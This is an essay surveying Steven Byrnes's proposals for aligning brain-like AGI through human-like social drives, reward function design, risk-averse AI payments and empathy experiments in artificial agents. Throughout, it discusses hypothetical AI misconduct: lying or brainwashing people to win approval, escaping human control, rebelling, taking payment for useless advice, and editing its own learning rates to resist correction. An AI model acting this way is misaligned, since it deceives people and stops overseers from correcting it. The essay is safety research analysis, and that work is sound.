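On the desire-first route, Bob starts out loving wine. He gets excited when he meets people who know a lot about it, and this excitement turns into admiration. He then wants their approval, and they approve of connoisseurs. Byrnes thinks there may also be "cross-talk" in the brain between Bob's own pleasure in wine and his thoughts about how others see him. Byrnes used to explain this as a mistake, in which people assume that others share their tastes. A very intelligent AGI would soon correct such a mistake, so he hopes that the cross-talk doesn't depend on a false belief. He regards this as an important open question.

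The person-first route would let developers choose whose approval an AGI wants. But even if they choose a scrupulous man named Hugh, they can't control what the AGI learns from him. Hugh sometimes approves because the AGI was honest and sometimes for other reasons, and what these occasions have in common is that he expresses approval. The AGI is therefore likely to learn to want the approval itself, just as an agent rewarded by a supervisor's smile may come to value the smile and lie when lying is a better way to get it.

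He prefers the desire-first route, starting from a dislike of confusion rather than a love of wine. This dislike would not help with safety by itself, because any agent with goals wants to avoid confusion. But he thinks it develops in some people into pride in being honest and clear with others. He explains his own scrupulous honesty this way, and also his urge to tell people whatever he has just worked out.

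The evidence for this is Byrnes's account of himself, and he wonders whether he likes the idea because it is familiar. Many people love solving puzzles but are still secretive or dishonest. Byrnes also admits that nobody who knew about algorithms but not about people would propose such a roundabout way to make an AI truthful. He can see this as terrifying, because a complicated arrangement may break in unfamiliar conditions, or as encouraging, because there could be a simpler principle behind it that nobody has noticed.

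### What the AGI should want

Byrnes tentatively favours an AGI that is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It could read every book and website but not change them. It would try to work out what people should do about the arrival of superintelligence, discuss the options with them, and keep arguing when it thought they were wrong. He says of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he thinks the other plans are worse.

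He judges each plan by whether programmers could install the motive, whether people would agree to the plan, and whether it would quickly protect the world from somebody else's ruthless ASI. He includes the last test because he forecasts that other groups would be at most a year or two behind, and it rules out many plans. An AGI that safely cured cancer, for example, would be welcome but would not reduce the danger from other groups' ASI.

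The truth-seeking AGI does best on agreement, since it only talks. It may fail to protect the world because people may not believe it. They might trust it more if it had a record of correct forecasts. They might also trust it more if it were very persuasive, but then it could persuade them of something false. If it cares too much about the future, it will escape and act by itself, and if it cares too little, it won't concentrate on what is important. Byrnes thinks some people care the right amount, so an AGI could too.

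An obvious alternative is a corrigible AGI, meaning here an assistant that wants to help people with whatever they are doing. Most people aren't trying to protect the world from ASI, so Byrnes doubts such an assistant would either. He also expects it to tell people what they want to hear. It will flatter them if it wants their approval now, and may brainwash them if it wants their approval in the end. Even an AGI that was proud of being helpful might stay quiet about people's mistakes, because most people don't consider it kind to keep contradicting someone.

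Developers could instead give the AGI one narrow engineering problem and no other interests. Byrnes knows of no such problem whose solution would be enough. Some of his colleagues suggest whole brain emulation. The AGI would have a couple of years at best to achieve this, and it might have to invent injectable robots that could record trillions of synapses. Others would like it to work out a safer design for ASI, but nobody has reduced that to a list of well-defined mathematical problems.

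The last alternative is an AGI that decides what to do about ASI and does it without asking. Byrnes is fairly confident that it could prevent rogue ASIs, but he expects it to escape human control, after which the outcome would depend on its idea of a good future. This makes it harder to align than an AGI that gives advice, though an adviser that lost patience with us would also act without asking.

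These verdicts depend heavily on Byrnes's expectation of a very fast takeoff. If people had ten years instead of one, an honest assistant or an AGI that solved narrow problems could be very useful.

#### An AGI that avoids risks

A commenter on the post proposed another motive, risk aversion, taken from a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world, so people could pay it to cooperate whatever its other goals were.

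Byrnes replied with an example in which people ask a risk-averse ASI how to stop someone else's rogue ASI. If it rebels, it has a 50 percent chance of getting everything it wants and otherwise ends up with nothing. If it gives honest advice, there is a probability X that people accept the advice, the plan works and the ASI enjoys its payment. Otherwise the rogue ASI destroys everyone, and it again ends up with nothing. If getting everything is worth 1 to it and the payment is worth g, honesty beats rebellion only when

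X × g > 0.5

An extremely risk-averse AI values the payment almost as much as the whole universe, so g is close to 1. But it can't be more than 1, so X has to be above 50 percent however risk-averse the AI is. Byrnes thinks stopping a rogue ASI is too hard for that to be likely. The AI could also give advice that sounds good but won't work, and collect its payment before the disaster.

The commenter granted that this was a flaw, but answered that people could stop checking the AI's plans and let it act, which might raise X to 99 percent or more. Byrnes replied that such an AI wouldn't need to rebel because it would already be free. The commenter disagreed, arguing that an AI in charge of its own payment would still find cooperation at least as safe as rebellion.

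### Reward function design as a field

Byrnes can't yet write the reward function this would require. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he complains that hardly anyone else is trying. He says a 300-page RL textbook will probably have a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. He finds the same imbalance among neuroscientists interested in AI, who study how the brain learns from reward but mostly ignore how the hypothalamus and brainstem determine what is rewarded.

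*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes how experts usually search for a reward function by hand until the system performs well. The results can be poor. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applies eight simple checks to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and reports flaws in nearly all of them. In inverse reward design, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on, the AI treats the reward function it receives as evidence of what the programmer wanted, which helps it decide when not to trust that function.

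RL researchers normally use Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that for some tasks, no such reward function will work. For example, suppose we want an AI to do what it says, so it may say "yes" and act, or say "no" and not act. Let the rewards for saying yes and no be a₁ and a₂, and let the rewards for acting and not acting be b₁ and b₂, whatever it said before. The two honest combinations earn a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂, and the two dishonest ones earn a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the honest combinations can't both beat the dishonest ones. Programmers can fix this case by letting the reward depend on what the AI said earlier.

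Byrnes wants rewards that also depend on what the AI is thinking. He collected his ideas in *Reward Function Design* (2025), but says he hasn't managed to fit them together. In the discussion of that post, he distinguished designing a reward function from deciding what an AGI should want, because training with a good reward may still produce a different desire. He added that if programmers could write the right motive directly in code, they might as well remove the reinforcement learning. He also accepts that there may be no reward function that makes an AGI care about people, and says this would be good to know.

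His next project is to compare the large literature on human personality with his theory of innate drives. He suspects that people differ partly because the same drives are stronger in some than in others. If he could work out which strengths lead to which kinds of adult, developers would have some idea of how to build an AGI that cares more about the truth than pleasing people. A reader who had spent some time on the question warned him that little research connects personality to genes or the brain, and that he might be starting from scratch.

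## How borrowed social drives could fail in a powerful AI

Even if developers find a reward function that makes a brain-like AGI sympathetic, honest and proud of being both, the drives that made it kind in training might not keep it kind. It would be a new kind of mind with more power than any person has ever had. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes examines several ways this could go wrong, partly through a debate between an imaginary pessimist and optimist that neither wins outright.

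### The wrong moral circle

An AGI with sympathy could still feel none for people, and be as indifferent to their welfare as most of us are to that of bacteria. It could also extend its sympathy too widely. If it worried about the feelings of teddy bears, it would spend resources on them that it could have spent on people.

People make both mistakes. Byrnes thinks our inborn detectors for faces, voices and touch reliably make us care about our families and not about bacteria, but individuals and cultures differ about what lies in between. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may notice that her friends care about bees and start to care about them too. Byrnes speculates that until about 1300 to 800 BC, adults in the ancient Near East responded to realistic statues as if they were alive. That would help explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols and took them to visit other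 idols. If he is right, the same inborn detectors have produced very different moral circles, so copying the detectors won't settle whom an AGI cares about.

The AGI would also have a motive to wrongly dismiss others' suffering, because thinking about it would be unpleasant. The same motive leads people to stop calling a miserable friend. An AGI that read the news from every country would find a great deal of suffering. Ending that suffering might take years, but the AGI would feel better at once if it came to see the victims as unimportant.

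A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* added that a moral circle can fade gradually instead of having an edge. The commenter imagined an AGI devoted to one country's national security, whose concern for people shrinks with their geographic or ideological distance from it. If concern falls with the square of distance, someone ten times as far away counts for a hundredth as much, or a ten-thousandth if it falls with the fourth power. Such an AGI might seem perfectly kind to its testers, since they would be close to it.

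Unlike evolution, developers can tune the detectors and test the AGI on people unlike its makers. Experience can also extend concern to outsiders, as it did for rats that began freeing strangers of another strain after living with one rat of that strain. The AGI would still have a motive to look away, and countering it will probably take another motive, such as pride in being fair.

#### Friends without enemies

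Byrnes would leave out the rewards that people get from an enemy's suffering. One commenter doubts that developers can separate friendship from enmity. The commenter thinks cooperation and competition develop together at every scale, and expects more capable systems to resist the separation more strongly. There is little evidence for Byrnes's view that the circuits are separable either, since nobody has found the cells involved.

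Part of the disagreement may come from confusing opposition to an enemy with enjoyment of the enemy's pain. An AGI that cares about its friends has a reason to oppose anyone who threatens them, and no choice of reward function will remove that reason. But it needn't enjoy the enemy's pain. If the circuits are separable, developers could remove the enjoyment, which is what makes people keep hurting an enemy who is no longer a threat.

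### Kindness without equals

Most people live among others of roughly equal power, who can catch them misbehaving and make them ashamed. Byrnes's pessimist thinks Approval Reward depends on this. In the pessimist's view, Approval Reward leads people of similar power to cooperate somewhat, but nobody could shame an ASI that didn't want to be shamed.

Byrnes gives his own experience as evidence. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. He imagines this because it is at least slightly plausible. An ASI could think of lies that nobody could conceivably detect, so it might never imagine being caught. Unlike the AI that learned to lie about hard calculations, which never minded lying, this one would mind as long as it could imagine being caught.

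If the ASI mainly wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so they could adore it more than anyone can now.

The optimist looks more closely at the same experience. Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much care. Yet when he is confident he is right, he is happy to contradict people in public, knowing they will think less of him. A simple fear of disapproval would produce the opposite pattern. He concludes he is protecting an image of himself as honest and correct. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests that people constantly simulate the reactions of others, including absent people whose opinions they have internalised, which could support such pride even in private.

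One commenter replied that confidence in being right includes some expectation that others will eventually agree. An ASI might lose even that expectation if nobody could ever follow its reasoning.

Another commenter suspected that people who seem to love the truth are seeking status without knowing it, which matters because Byrnes wants to model an AGI on such people. Byrnes answers that the genome couldn't specify a goal as abstract as status, for the same reason that it can't specify which neurons represent "my friend is sad". He adds that it also couldn't hide one particular fact from a learning system. He compares this to editing an image classifier's source code so that, after training on ordinary pictures, it is confused only about the tyres of a Toyota Camry. He also points out that people sometimes defend a principle when they expect everyone to scorn them for it. The answer is coherent,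 but most of it depends on his theory of the brain, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts the theory.

#### What people do when nobody can see

Economists have run experiments on this for decades, often with the dictator game, in which one person receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger. Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011) combined 616 versions of the experiment. On average, people gave away 28 percent of the money, and 36 percent gave nothing.

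In many of these games, the stranger can't identify the giver but the experimenter can. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues ran a double-blind version in *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1994), using sealed envelopes and blank slips of paper so that nobody could tell who had given what. Nearly two-thirds of the participants kept the whole $10, and fewer than one in ten gave $4 or more. Forsythe and colleagues published a similar game without this secrecy in the same year, and about a fifth of their participants kept everything.

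The elaborate secrecy may itself have suggested to participants that the experimenters expected them to be selfish, so this result may support the pessimist less strongly than it appears to. *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!* (Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder, 2012) kept the procedures nearly the same with and without anonymity from the experimenter, and found no significant difference in behavior.

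Dana, Cain and Dawes found a subtler kind of dependence on others in *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (2006). In their dictator game, people could divide $10 with a stranger however they liked or leave with $9. If they left, the stranger got nothing and never learned about the game. About a third left, though they could have stayed and kept all $10, so they were paying a dollar to avoid disappointing someone. Almost nobody paid to leave when the stranger wouldn't find out about the game even if they stayed. Some of what looks like generosity is evidently concern about what the other person will think.

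Honesty holds up better than generosity. In a common experiment, people roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number, so nobody can prove that any one of them lied. If the payment were $1 per spot, honest people would average $3.50 and people who always reported a six would get $6. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants and found that people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, which in this example means an average of about $4.10. This is encouraging for Byrnes, since honesty is the virtue he most wants an AGI to have.

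#### What people do with power

The dictator in these games has power over one stranger and a few dollars. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan and colleagues varied how much power people had. They put some participants in charge of groups and let them choose payments that enriched themselves but shrank the group's total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers or more ways to enforce their will. The second study followed leaders over repeated decisions. Those who had scored as honest beforehand behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the corrupting effect of power.

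*Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles and colleagues, 2012) found a more hopeful result. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour in people for whom being moral was a small part of their identity, and with less selfish behaviour in those for whom it was a large part. This is roughly what the optimist should expect if pride in one's character can replace the fear of exposure.

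These experiments are weak evidence about how an ASI would behave. The sums were small, the sessions were short, and the participants knew they were in a study. More importantly, they had all spent their lives among people who could reward and shame them, and they returned to those people afterwards. The experiments show that people keep some kindness and a good deal of honesty during an hour without observers. The pessimist is worried about an agent that goes unobserved for years, and the second study of leaders, where behaviour got worse with experience, is more relevant to that worry.

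Political history covers longer periods but is hard to interpret. Byrnes's optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great though not absolute power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee's government jailed opponents without trial, which might count against that view.

Byrnes concludes that some virtue-based motives would survive extreme power, but only if the agent's pride comes more from its own likes and dislikes than from other people's praise. The human evidence is consistent with this but doesn't show how to produce that kind of pride reliably. Even a small failure rate among people is a serious problem if there will be only one ASI.

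An AGI might have equals if there were several AGIs. A commenter suggested that a good AGI able to survive an attack and strike back could deter a bad one. Byrnes thinks this could work, but the good AGI would probably have to take over most of the world's computing power, defend it with robots, and stop depending on human infrastructure. This would restore a balance of power between AIs but destroy whatever balance was left between AIs and people.

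### When long-term goals wear down principles

Even an AGI that never broke its principles might find a way around them. AI safety researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. If a rule blocks an agent's best strategy for reaching a goal, the agent uses the most similar strategy that the rule doesn't block. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay that argues for giving AIs virtue-like or rule-like motives, acknowledges that it leaves this problem open.

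Byrnes's pessimist gives the example of an AGI whose sympathy inclines it to drug people into bliss, but whose wish for approval makes it obey the norms against doing so. Its advice and the products it designs still slowly make people more comfortable with artificial happiness. The AGI may not intend this. Human culture also drifts a long way as people follow local incentives, with hardly anyone planning it.

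Suppose, with invented numbers, that we rate policies from 0 (people are left entirely to themselves) to 100 (bliss is compulsory), and that society currently accepts anything up to 20. The AGI only ever goes one point beyond what society accepts, and each time people get used to the new level. After 80 steps they accept 100, although no single step offended anyone very much.

The optimist replies that a virtuous AGI clever enough to plan centuries ahead would notice that its actions were shifting human values. If it disliked manipulating people, it would dislike this pattern too and try to avoid it. On this view, human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single ASI would be in charge.

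The pessimist accuses the optimist of inconsistency. Virtue-based motives were supposed to be safe because they concern how one acts now, but the optimist is now relying on them to make an AGI care about the world centuries ahead. The optimist answers that people think of their lives as stories with a past, a present and a future, so an AGI could take pride both in being decent today and in having been a good influence on the world. The pessimist grants that this sounds nice, but says the two will sometimes conflict, and nobody has shown that the AGI would then put its long-term influence first.

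An AGI that foresees the drift still needs a standard to judge it by. In the example, an AGI that compares each step with the norms of the day will approve all 80 steps, while one that compares the result with the norms at the start will object almost immediately. If the AGI's pride depends on the approval of the people around it, it will judge by the norms of the day, and its conscience will drift along with everyone else's. This gives developers another reason to want pride that doesn't depend on living admirers. But an AGI that always held people to the norms of its starting date would also have prevented most moral progress.

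Byrnes now thinks his pessimist was wrong to call the problem insoluble in principle, but he still thinks it could happen in practice if sympathy is too strong. When the optimist points out that people don't force each other into bliss, the pessimist predicts that in the long run they will.

### Whether to keep training its reactions

Byrnes's optimist suggests that if people stay kind only because they occasionally get real approval or actually get caught, researchers might find the mechanism responsible and alter it so that an AGI could stay kind without either. The pessimist replies that this won't work, for a deep reason. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), an earlier post by Byrnes, explains that reason.

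A brain-like AGI keeps updating both its desires and its understanding of the world. Developers can't stop it learning about the world without making it useless. They could stop its desires from changing or let them keep changing, but both options cause problems.

A reward function might label an AGI's statements as honest or dishonest based on whether listeners end up with true beliefs on a list of test questions. If the AGI keeps learning from these labels, its desires will match them more and more closely, including their mistakes. Eventually it will discover that it can mislead people about anything not on the list and still earn the label "honest". Byrnes compares the pressure towards such discoveries to a river flowing to the sea. A designer can try to manage the river but should expect it to find a way through.

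If developers stop the updates after a few years, the AGI keeps the dislike of lying that it had by then, but its picture of the world continues to change. It might later communicate by building simulations that people can walk around in. It would have no trained reaction to a simulation that is accurate in every detail but deeply misleading as a whole, because it had never encountered one when its idea of lying formed. Its eventual desires also depend on which experiences it happened to have before the updates stopped.

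The AGI may itself choose to keep its desires from changing. It could avoid experiences that would change them, as a person might avoid addictive drugs. It could also edit its own learning rates, which would be much easier than brain surgery is for a person. Byrnes imagines a man who has long campaigned for nuclear disarmament and refuses a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. An AGI with long-term goals would usually refuse such a change too. Developers will be grateful for this if its desires are good by then, but otherwise they will have lost the chance to correct them.

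#### Omega and the aliens

Human compassion avoids the worst of both outcomes, at least for a while. Byrnes illustrates this by imagining that Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in the eye of a distant alien and protect 100,000 people from HIV, so he presses it. The offers get worse each day. By the tenth day, pressing it would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get his wife a small bubble tea. He refuses, even though nobody would ever know if he pressed it.

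An AI that had learned from undetected rule-breaking would press the button every time. Byrnes doesn't, because he finds the thought of the aliens suffering unpleasant, even though he has never met them and they may not have faces. His explanation is that the brain's learned model of other people updates only when people are present. At other times it still reacts but doesn't learn, so he can't unlearn compassion from experiences in which the victims are far away.

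Byrnes once took this to mean that people avoid being ruthless because the updates pause. He now thinks he overstated the connection. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he writes that the reward has to depend on the right thing, which is the belief that the aliens are happy. Pausing updates by itself produces phobias and caution. This correction makes the designer's job clearer but no easier, because the model still has to learn from something when people are present, and an ASI could control what those people say and do.

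### Locking in values or letting them drift

Developers face a similar dilemma over whether to make any of an AGI's values permanent, such as its belief that torture is wrong. If they don't, they can't predict what it will want after radical changes in technology and knowledge. If they do, they prevent it from growing morally and may make it brittle, since the fixed values might not make sense in the new circumstances.

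An AGI could transform its concepts just by thinking hard about philosophy, without any new technology. The writer Wei Dai has argued that losing one's faith in God is a fairly mild change of this kind, since the world still contains oneself and other people. Coming to see the world as nothing but microscopic particles is a much bigger change. An AGI that cared about people and came to think in those terms would have to decide which arrangements of particles still counted.

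Byrnes says he kept rejecting one plan because of one half of a dilemma and the next because of the other half, until it began to look like a proof that alignment has no solution. He now thinks this was a mistake, because human society has always faced the same dilemmas and would face them even if AGI were impossible. His tentative answer is to keep updating the AGI's reactions and let its values develop, as happens in people, and rely on it to protect the values it considers important. He also hopes to postpone the worst of the problem by having the AGI advise people about new technologies before anyone deploys them.

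The comparison with human society offers limited reassurance because society has its own checks on drifting values. People drift in different directions, so they can see each other's mistakes, and they die and are replaced by children born with the usual drives. In an AGI that keeps learning, the reward function would take the place of those inborn drives and pull its values back towards the same source. But this correction can only be as good as the reward function's labels, which brings back the problem of the misleading but "honest" AGI.

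One commenter's solution is to build an AI that predicts where changes to itself will lead. If it foresaw that a change would end in torture, it could refuse the change because torture is bad. The commenter warned that the AI must not use this foresight to defend every accidental preference it started with, and that it would need decent initial values and some independent motive to defer to people. This sensibly describes what developers should want, but it assumes that the AI's present judgment is good enough to tell which of its values are accidents.

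Leaving human drives out of an AGI would be riskier if a single AGI became dominant. Byrnes thinks many of these drives, including those behind play, love and loneliness, aren't useful for alignment, and he would leave them out of the first AGI. But he conceded to a commenter that whatever a single dominant AGI doesn't value might be missing from the future forever. For example, an AGI that felt no connection to laughter might see no reason to preserve it.

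### Bodies, speed and company

Byrnes worries that human drives need human surroundings, both during an AGI's upbringing and throughout its working life. In *My AGI safety research*, he doubts that anyone could provide an AGI with equivalent surroundings.

Speed alone could make human reactions much rarer relative to an AGI's experience. Suppose a person is awake for 16 hours a day and spends four of them with other people. She gets one hour of real human reactions for every four waking hours. An AGI that thinks a hundred times faster experiences 2,400 hours of thinking in a day. If it also spends four hours of that day in conversation, it gets one hour of human reactions for every 600 hours of thinking. The rest of the time, it has only imagined approval to guide it, and that can drift far from what people would actually approve of before anyone objects. It could hold many conversations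 at once, but each person's reaction would still take as long to arrive.

An AGI might also spend most of its time with copies of itself, and it may then come to want their approval. Whether it has a body affects which concepts it can use. Soares's point that an AI may have nothing corresponding to pain also applies to brain-like AGI, unless developers deliberately give it an equivalent.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* replies that an AI's motives don't have to resemble ours, as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever the AI has a real opportunity to do something dangerous. This is a lower standard than copying a human character, and developers could meet it without solving every question about childhood and bodies. The standard helps less with an AGI that keeps learning, because each new invention brings opportunities that nobody tested the AGI on.

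### Paying an AI that dislikes risk

All these failures would do less damage if a misaligned AI still had a good reason to cooperate, so a commenter proposed risk aversion to Byrnes as an alternative. Byrnes first objected that a risk-averse ASI would still rebel unless honest advice was likely enough to work. The proposal deserves a closer look because it requires very little kindness.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the report by MacAskill and Thornley, recommends training AIs to value money and other resources roughly according to

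u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. However rich the AI becomes, its utility never quite reaches 1. Suppose that it has nothing now, thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability q, and thinks people would really pay it for cooperating with probability p. Failure in either case leaves it with nothing. A payment is then large enough if it exceeds

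x = (1/α) × ln(p / (p − q))

With risk aversion of α = 0.01, the AI would prefer cooperating for a 51 percent chance (p) of $394 to a 50 percent chance (q) of owning the universe. Spread over time, $394 is about 10 cents a day. At the same odds, an AI with no risk aversion would need to be offered almost the whole universe.

Greater risk aversion isn't always better. An AI with a much higher risk-aversion parameter α would steal a nearly certain $10 rather than take a 51 percent chance of $394.

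By the same formula, payment stops working once the AI is confident enough that a rebellion would succeed. If the AI is 98 percent sure of success and 99 percent sure of being paid, $460 still buys its cooperation. If it is 99.5 percent sure of success, no payment is large enough. MacAskill and Thornley accept this limit. They want to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal their own misalignment or help to align their successors.

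Byrnes also objected that an ASI could collect its payment for useless advice about stopping a rogue ASI. This is hard to fix by adjusting α. To resist the temptation to rebel, the AI must value a small, certain payment enough to accept a risk of later disaster, and the same preference gives it a reason to offer useless advice and take the payment. The commenter suggested paying the AI later, once people know the results. Byrnes replied that people would discover bad advice only when the rogue ASI killed them.

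The commenter would therefore let the AI act without waiting for approval. Byrnes answered that such an AI could run copies on a hundred servers, each with its own secret income, and would have no special interest in an offer of $500 from its makers. The commenter had a good mathematical reply, which is that under this utility function, extra wealth that the AI keeps in every outcome doesn't change its choice between two gambles, so it values the offer as it did when it was poor. But that doesn't give the AI a reason to earn the $500 by doing what people want when it could get the same amount safely elsewhere.

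Byrnes and the commenter also disagree about cost. The commenter thinks every developer could adopt the training method cheaply. Byrnes thinks the payments give people leverage over an AI only if they keep it under control, which would mean giving up trillions of dollars that AIs could earn by acting freely.

A reader of Forethought, the research group that published the report, raised another problem. If weaker AIs never rebel, people lose the warning a failed rebellion would give, and the first AI to try will be one sure to succeed. The reply was that an AI paid to produce convincing evidence of its own misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage.

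This is a good reply if AIs spend long enough at a stage where they are clever enough to make deals but not sure they could win. With language models, people might have years to build a record of keeping their promises. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to pass through that stage in months, or within a single training run, which would leave people little time to show that they keep their promises.

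## Experiments with empathy and prosocial reward in artificial agents

Nobody can yet test social drives in a brain-like AGI, but researchers have built small artificial agents that help each other. Others have trained language models to represent other people more like the models represent themselves. Such results would be reassuring about AGI only if the agent worked out what others need, instead of getting that information directly from the simulation. It would also have to keep helping when helping set back its own goals or when nobody was watching, and extend its concern to new situations and to beings unlike itself. No experiment so far comes close to meeting all of these conditions.

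### Rewards that depend on others

The simplest way to make an RL agent take account of others is to make its reward depend on theirs. Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind did this in "Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas" (2018). In a social dilemma, each agent does better by being selfish, but all of them do worse if everyone is. The researchers reduced an agent's reward when it earned more than the others or when it earned less, which helped groups of agents cooperate.

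These agents did not have to infer what the others earned, because the simulation gave them this information. Disliking inequality is also different from caring about anyone, since an agent that has less than its neighbour can reduce the difference by destroying what the neighbour has.

Bart Bussmann, Jacqueline Heinerman and Joel Lehman proposed something closer to the golden rule in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019). Their agent learns from its own rewards how good various situations are for itself. It then imagines itself in the position of the nearest other agent and applies the same estimates there. It chooses actions by a weighted average:

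value = β × (its own prospects) + (1 − β) × (its prospects in the other's place)

A β of 1 makes the agent entirely selfish. The design resembles Millidge's theory of empathy, in which a predictor that learned from one's own experience also responds to other people's. Millidge's predictor may learn to tell one's own experience from other people's, but this agent's predictor can't, because it learns only from the agent's own rewards.

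The method fails when others want different things from the agent. For example, a robot that isn't waterproof would assign a low value to being in a swimming pool, so it would try to pull out happy swimmers.

*EMOTE* (2023) notes that the other agent in Bussmann's work behaved randomly, which left little to understand about it. An agent trained with EMOTE infers what the other agent finds rewarding from that agent's behavior. Its own reward is then a weighted average of its gains and the other's inferred gains. In one test, both agents collect pellets, but a closed door blocks the other agent. Only the learner can open the door, by pressing a button that reduces its own reward. In the other test, pressing a button lets the learner gain reward for a while by harming the other agent. These tests are useful because in both, the learner has to give up reward to be considerate.

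### When an agent gives up its food

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) based a simulation on an experiment in which two capuchin monkeys sat on either side of a mesh, and the one with food often let the other have some. One simulated agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, doesn't. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, the Possessor either eats, which makes its own energy High, or passes the food, which makes the Partner's energy High. An agent with High energy that gets no food has a 10 percent chance of dropping to Low. The round ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps.

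The Possessor's reward comes from homeostasis, the regulation of the body's internal state. A quantity called the drive, D, measures how far the agent is from where it should be, and the agent gets reward when D falls. In this task, D is about 0.05 when energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low, so a hungry agent that eats gets a reward of about 2.94. To make the Possessor care about the Partner, Yoshida and Man add the Partner's drive to its own:

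D = D(Possessor) + w × D(Partner)

They set w to 0.5, so the Partner's hunger matters half as much to the Possessor as its own.

Suppose the Possessor's energy is High and the Partner's is Low. If the Possessor eats, nothing changes and the reward is 0. If it passes the food, it has a 10 percent chance of going hungry, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 2.94, or 0.29. Without the added term, it gains nothing by passing the food, so it eats. With the added term, it gains 0.5 × 2.94, or 1.47, because the Partner is no longer hungry. The expected reward for passing the food is then 1.47 − 0.29 = 1.18, so it passes the food.

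If both agents are hungry, the Possessor gets 2.94 for eating and 1.47 for passing, so it feeds itself first. It also wouldn't make an even sacrifice. If passing the food were certain to leave it hungry, the reward would be 1.47 − 2.94 = −1.47. At this setting, it will help only if its own risk of going hungry is below 50 percent. (This looks only one step ahead, whereas the trained agents also learn to take later rewards into account.)

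Yoshida and Man trained four kinds of Possessor, 20 times each. One kind received information about the Partner's energy, one had the Partner's drive added to its own, one had both, and one had neither. Only the Possessors with the added drive learned to share reliably. Those that could only see the Partner's hunger let it starve, even though this ended the round for both. Possessors with the added drive but no information passed food very often as a precaution, while those with both learned to pass it when the Partner was hungry.

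This neatly illustrates Byrnes's point that knowing about someone's pain doesn't make an agent want to help. It isn't much of a discovery, though, because Yoshida and Man show that eating is always the best choice for a Possessor that cares only about itself, so training found the behavior that the reward function implied. The simulation also gives the Possessor access to the Partner's true state, and the risk in sharing is usually a one-in-ten chance of being hungry.

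The pattern held in two environments where helping took more effort. In the first, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to the other. In the second, both agents moved around a field, and an agent whose energy fell too far couldn't move until its partner fed it. Accidents occasionally disabled healthy agents in the same way. Rescuing a partner could benefit the rescuer, which might need rescuing later, but agents without the added drive didn't learn to do it.

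### Reading a partner's expression

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) stopped telling the Possessor how hungry the Partner was. Instead, they gave each agent an outward expression, a set of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. The Possessor could see its own expression and energy, so it could learn to infer energy from expression. It then used the Partner's expression to estimate the Partner's hunger, and this estimate went into the reward.

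Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Byrnes's proposed circuit, in which a child learns to label her own feelings and briefly applies the labels to someone else's. It also avoids the unlearning problem in Millidge's theory. The part that reads expressions learns only from the Possessor's own body, so nothing trains it to stop responding to the Partner. Its output also feeds into the reward, so the critic has no error to correct.

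In the row of squares, pairs survived for about 350 steps when the Possessor could see the Partner's expression but the expression did not affect the Possessor's reward. They survived for about 2,150 steps when the estimated hunger was added to the reward, and for up to 2,800 when the Possessor could also see the expression.

When Yoshida and Man left the expression reader untrained, so that its estimates were more or less random, pairs still survived for between 1,100 and 1,650 steps on average. They didn't expect this and say it needs more study. One possible reason is that even an untrained reader's output varies with the Partner's expression, and keeping that output low may sometimes happen to involve feeding the Partner. If so, an agent can look caring while responding to a signal that only loosely tracks how its partner is doing. The same could be true of a more capable agent, and testers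 would have trouble noticing until the signal no longer matched the partner's condition.

The experiment depends on the generous assumption that both agents turn feelings into expressions in exactly the same way. People can't assume this even of chimpanzees, which are among our closest relatives, since a chimpanzee that appears to grin is often frightened. A machine's inner states would probably match human facial expressions much less well. In the field environment of both papers, the two agents also shared the same network weights, so each was in effect helping a copy of itself.

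Other groups are working on similar agents. In *Building altruistic and moral AI agent with brain-inspired affective empathy mechanisms* (2024), Zhao, Zeng and colleagues gave an agent an empathy mechanism modelled on the brain. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) cites this work and addresses theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. Some earlier models in this line of research use artificial neurons that communicate in spikes, which makes them brain-like in a different sense from Byrnes's. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) studies empathy in agents based on a theory in which the brain acts to make its predictions come true. The study is a simulation without human participants, as is normal for this research.

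### Self-other overlap in language models

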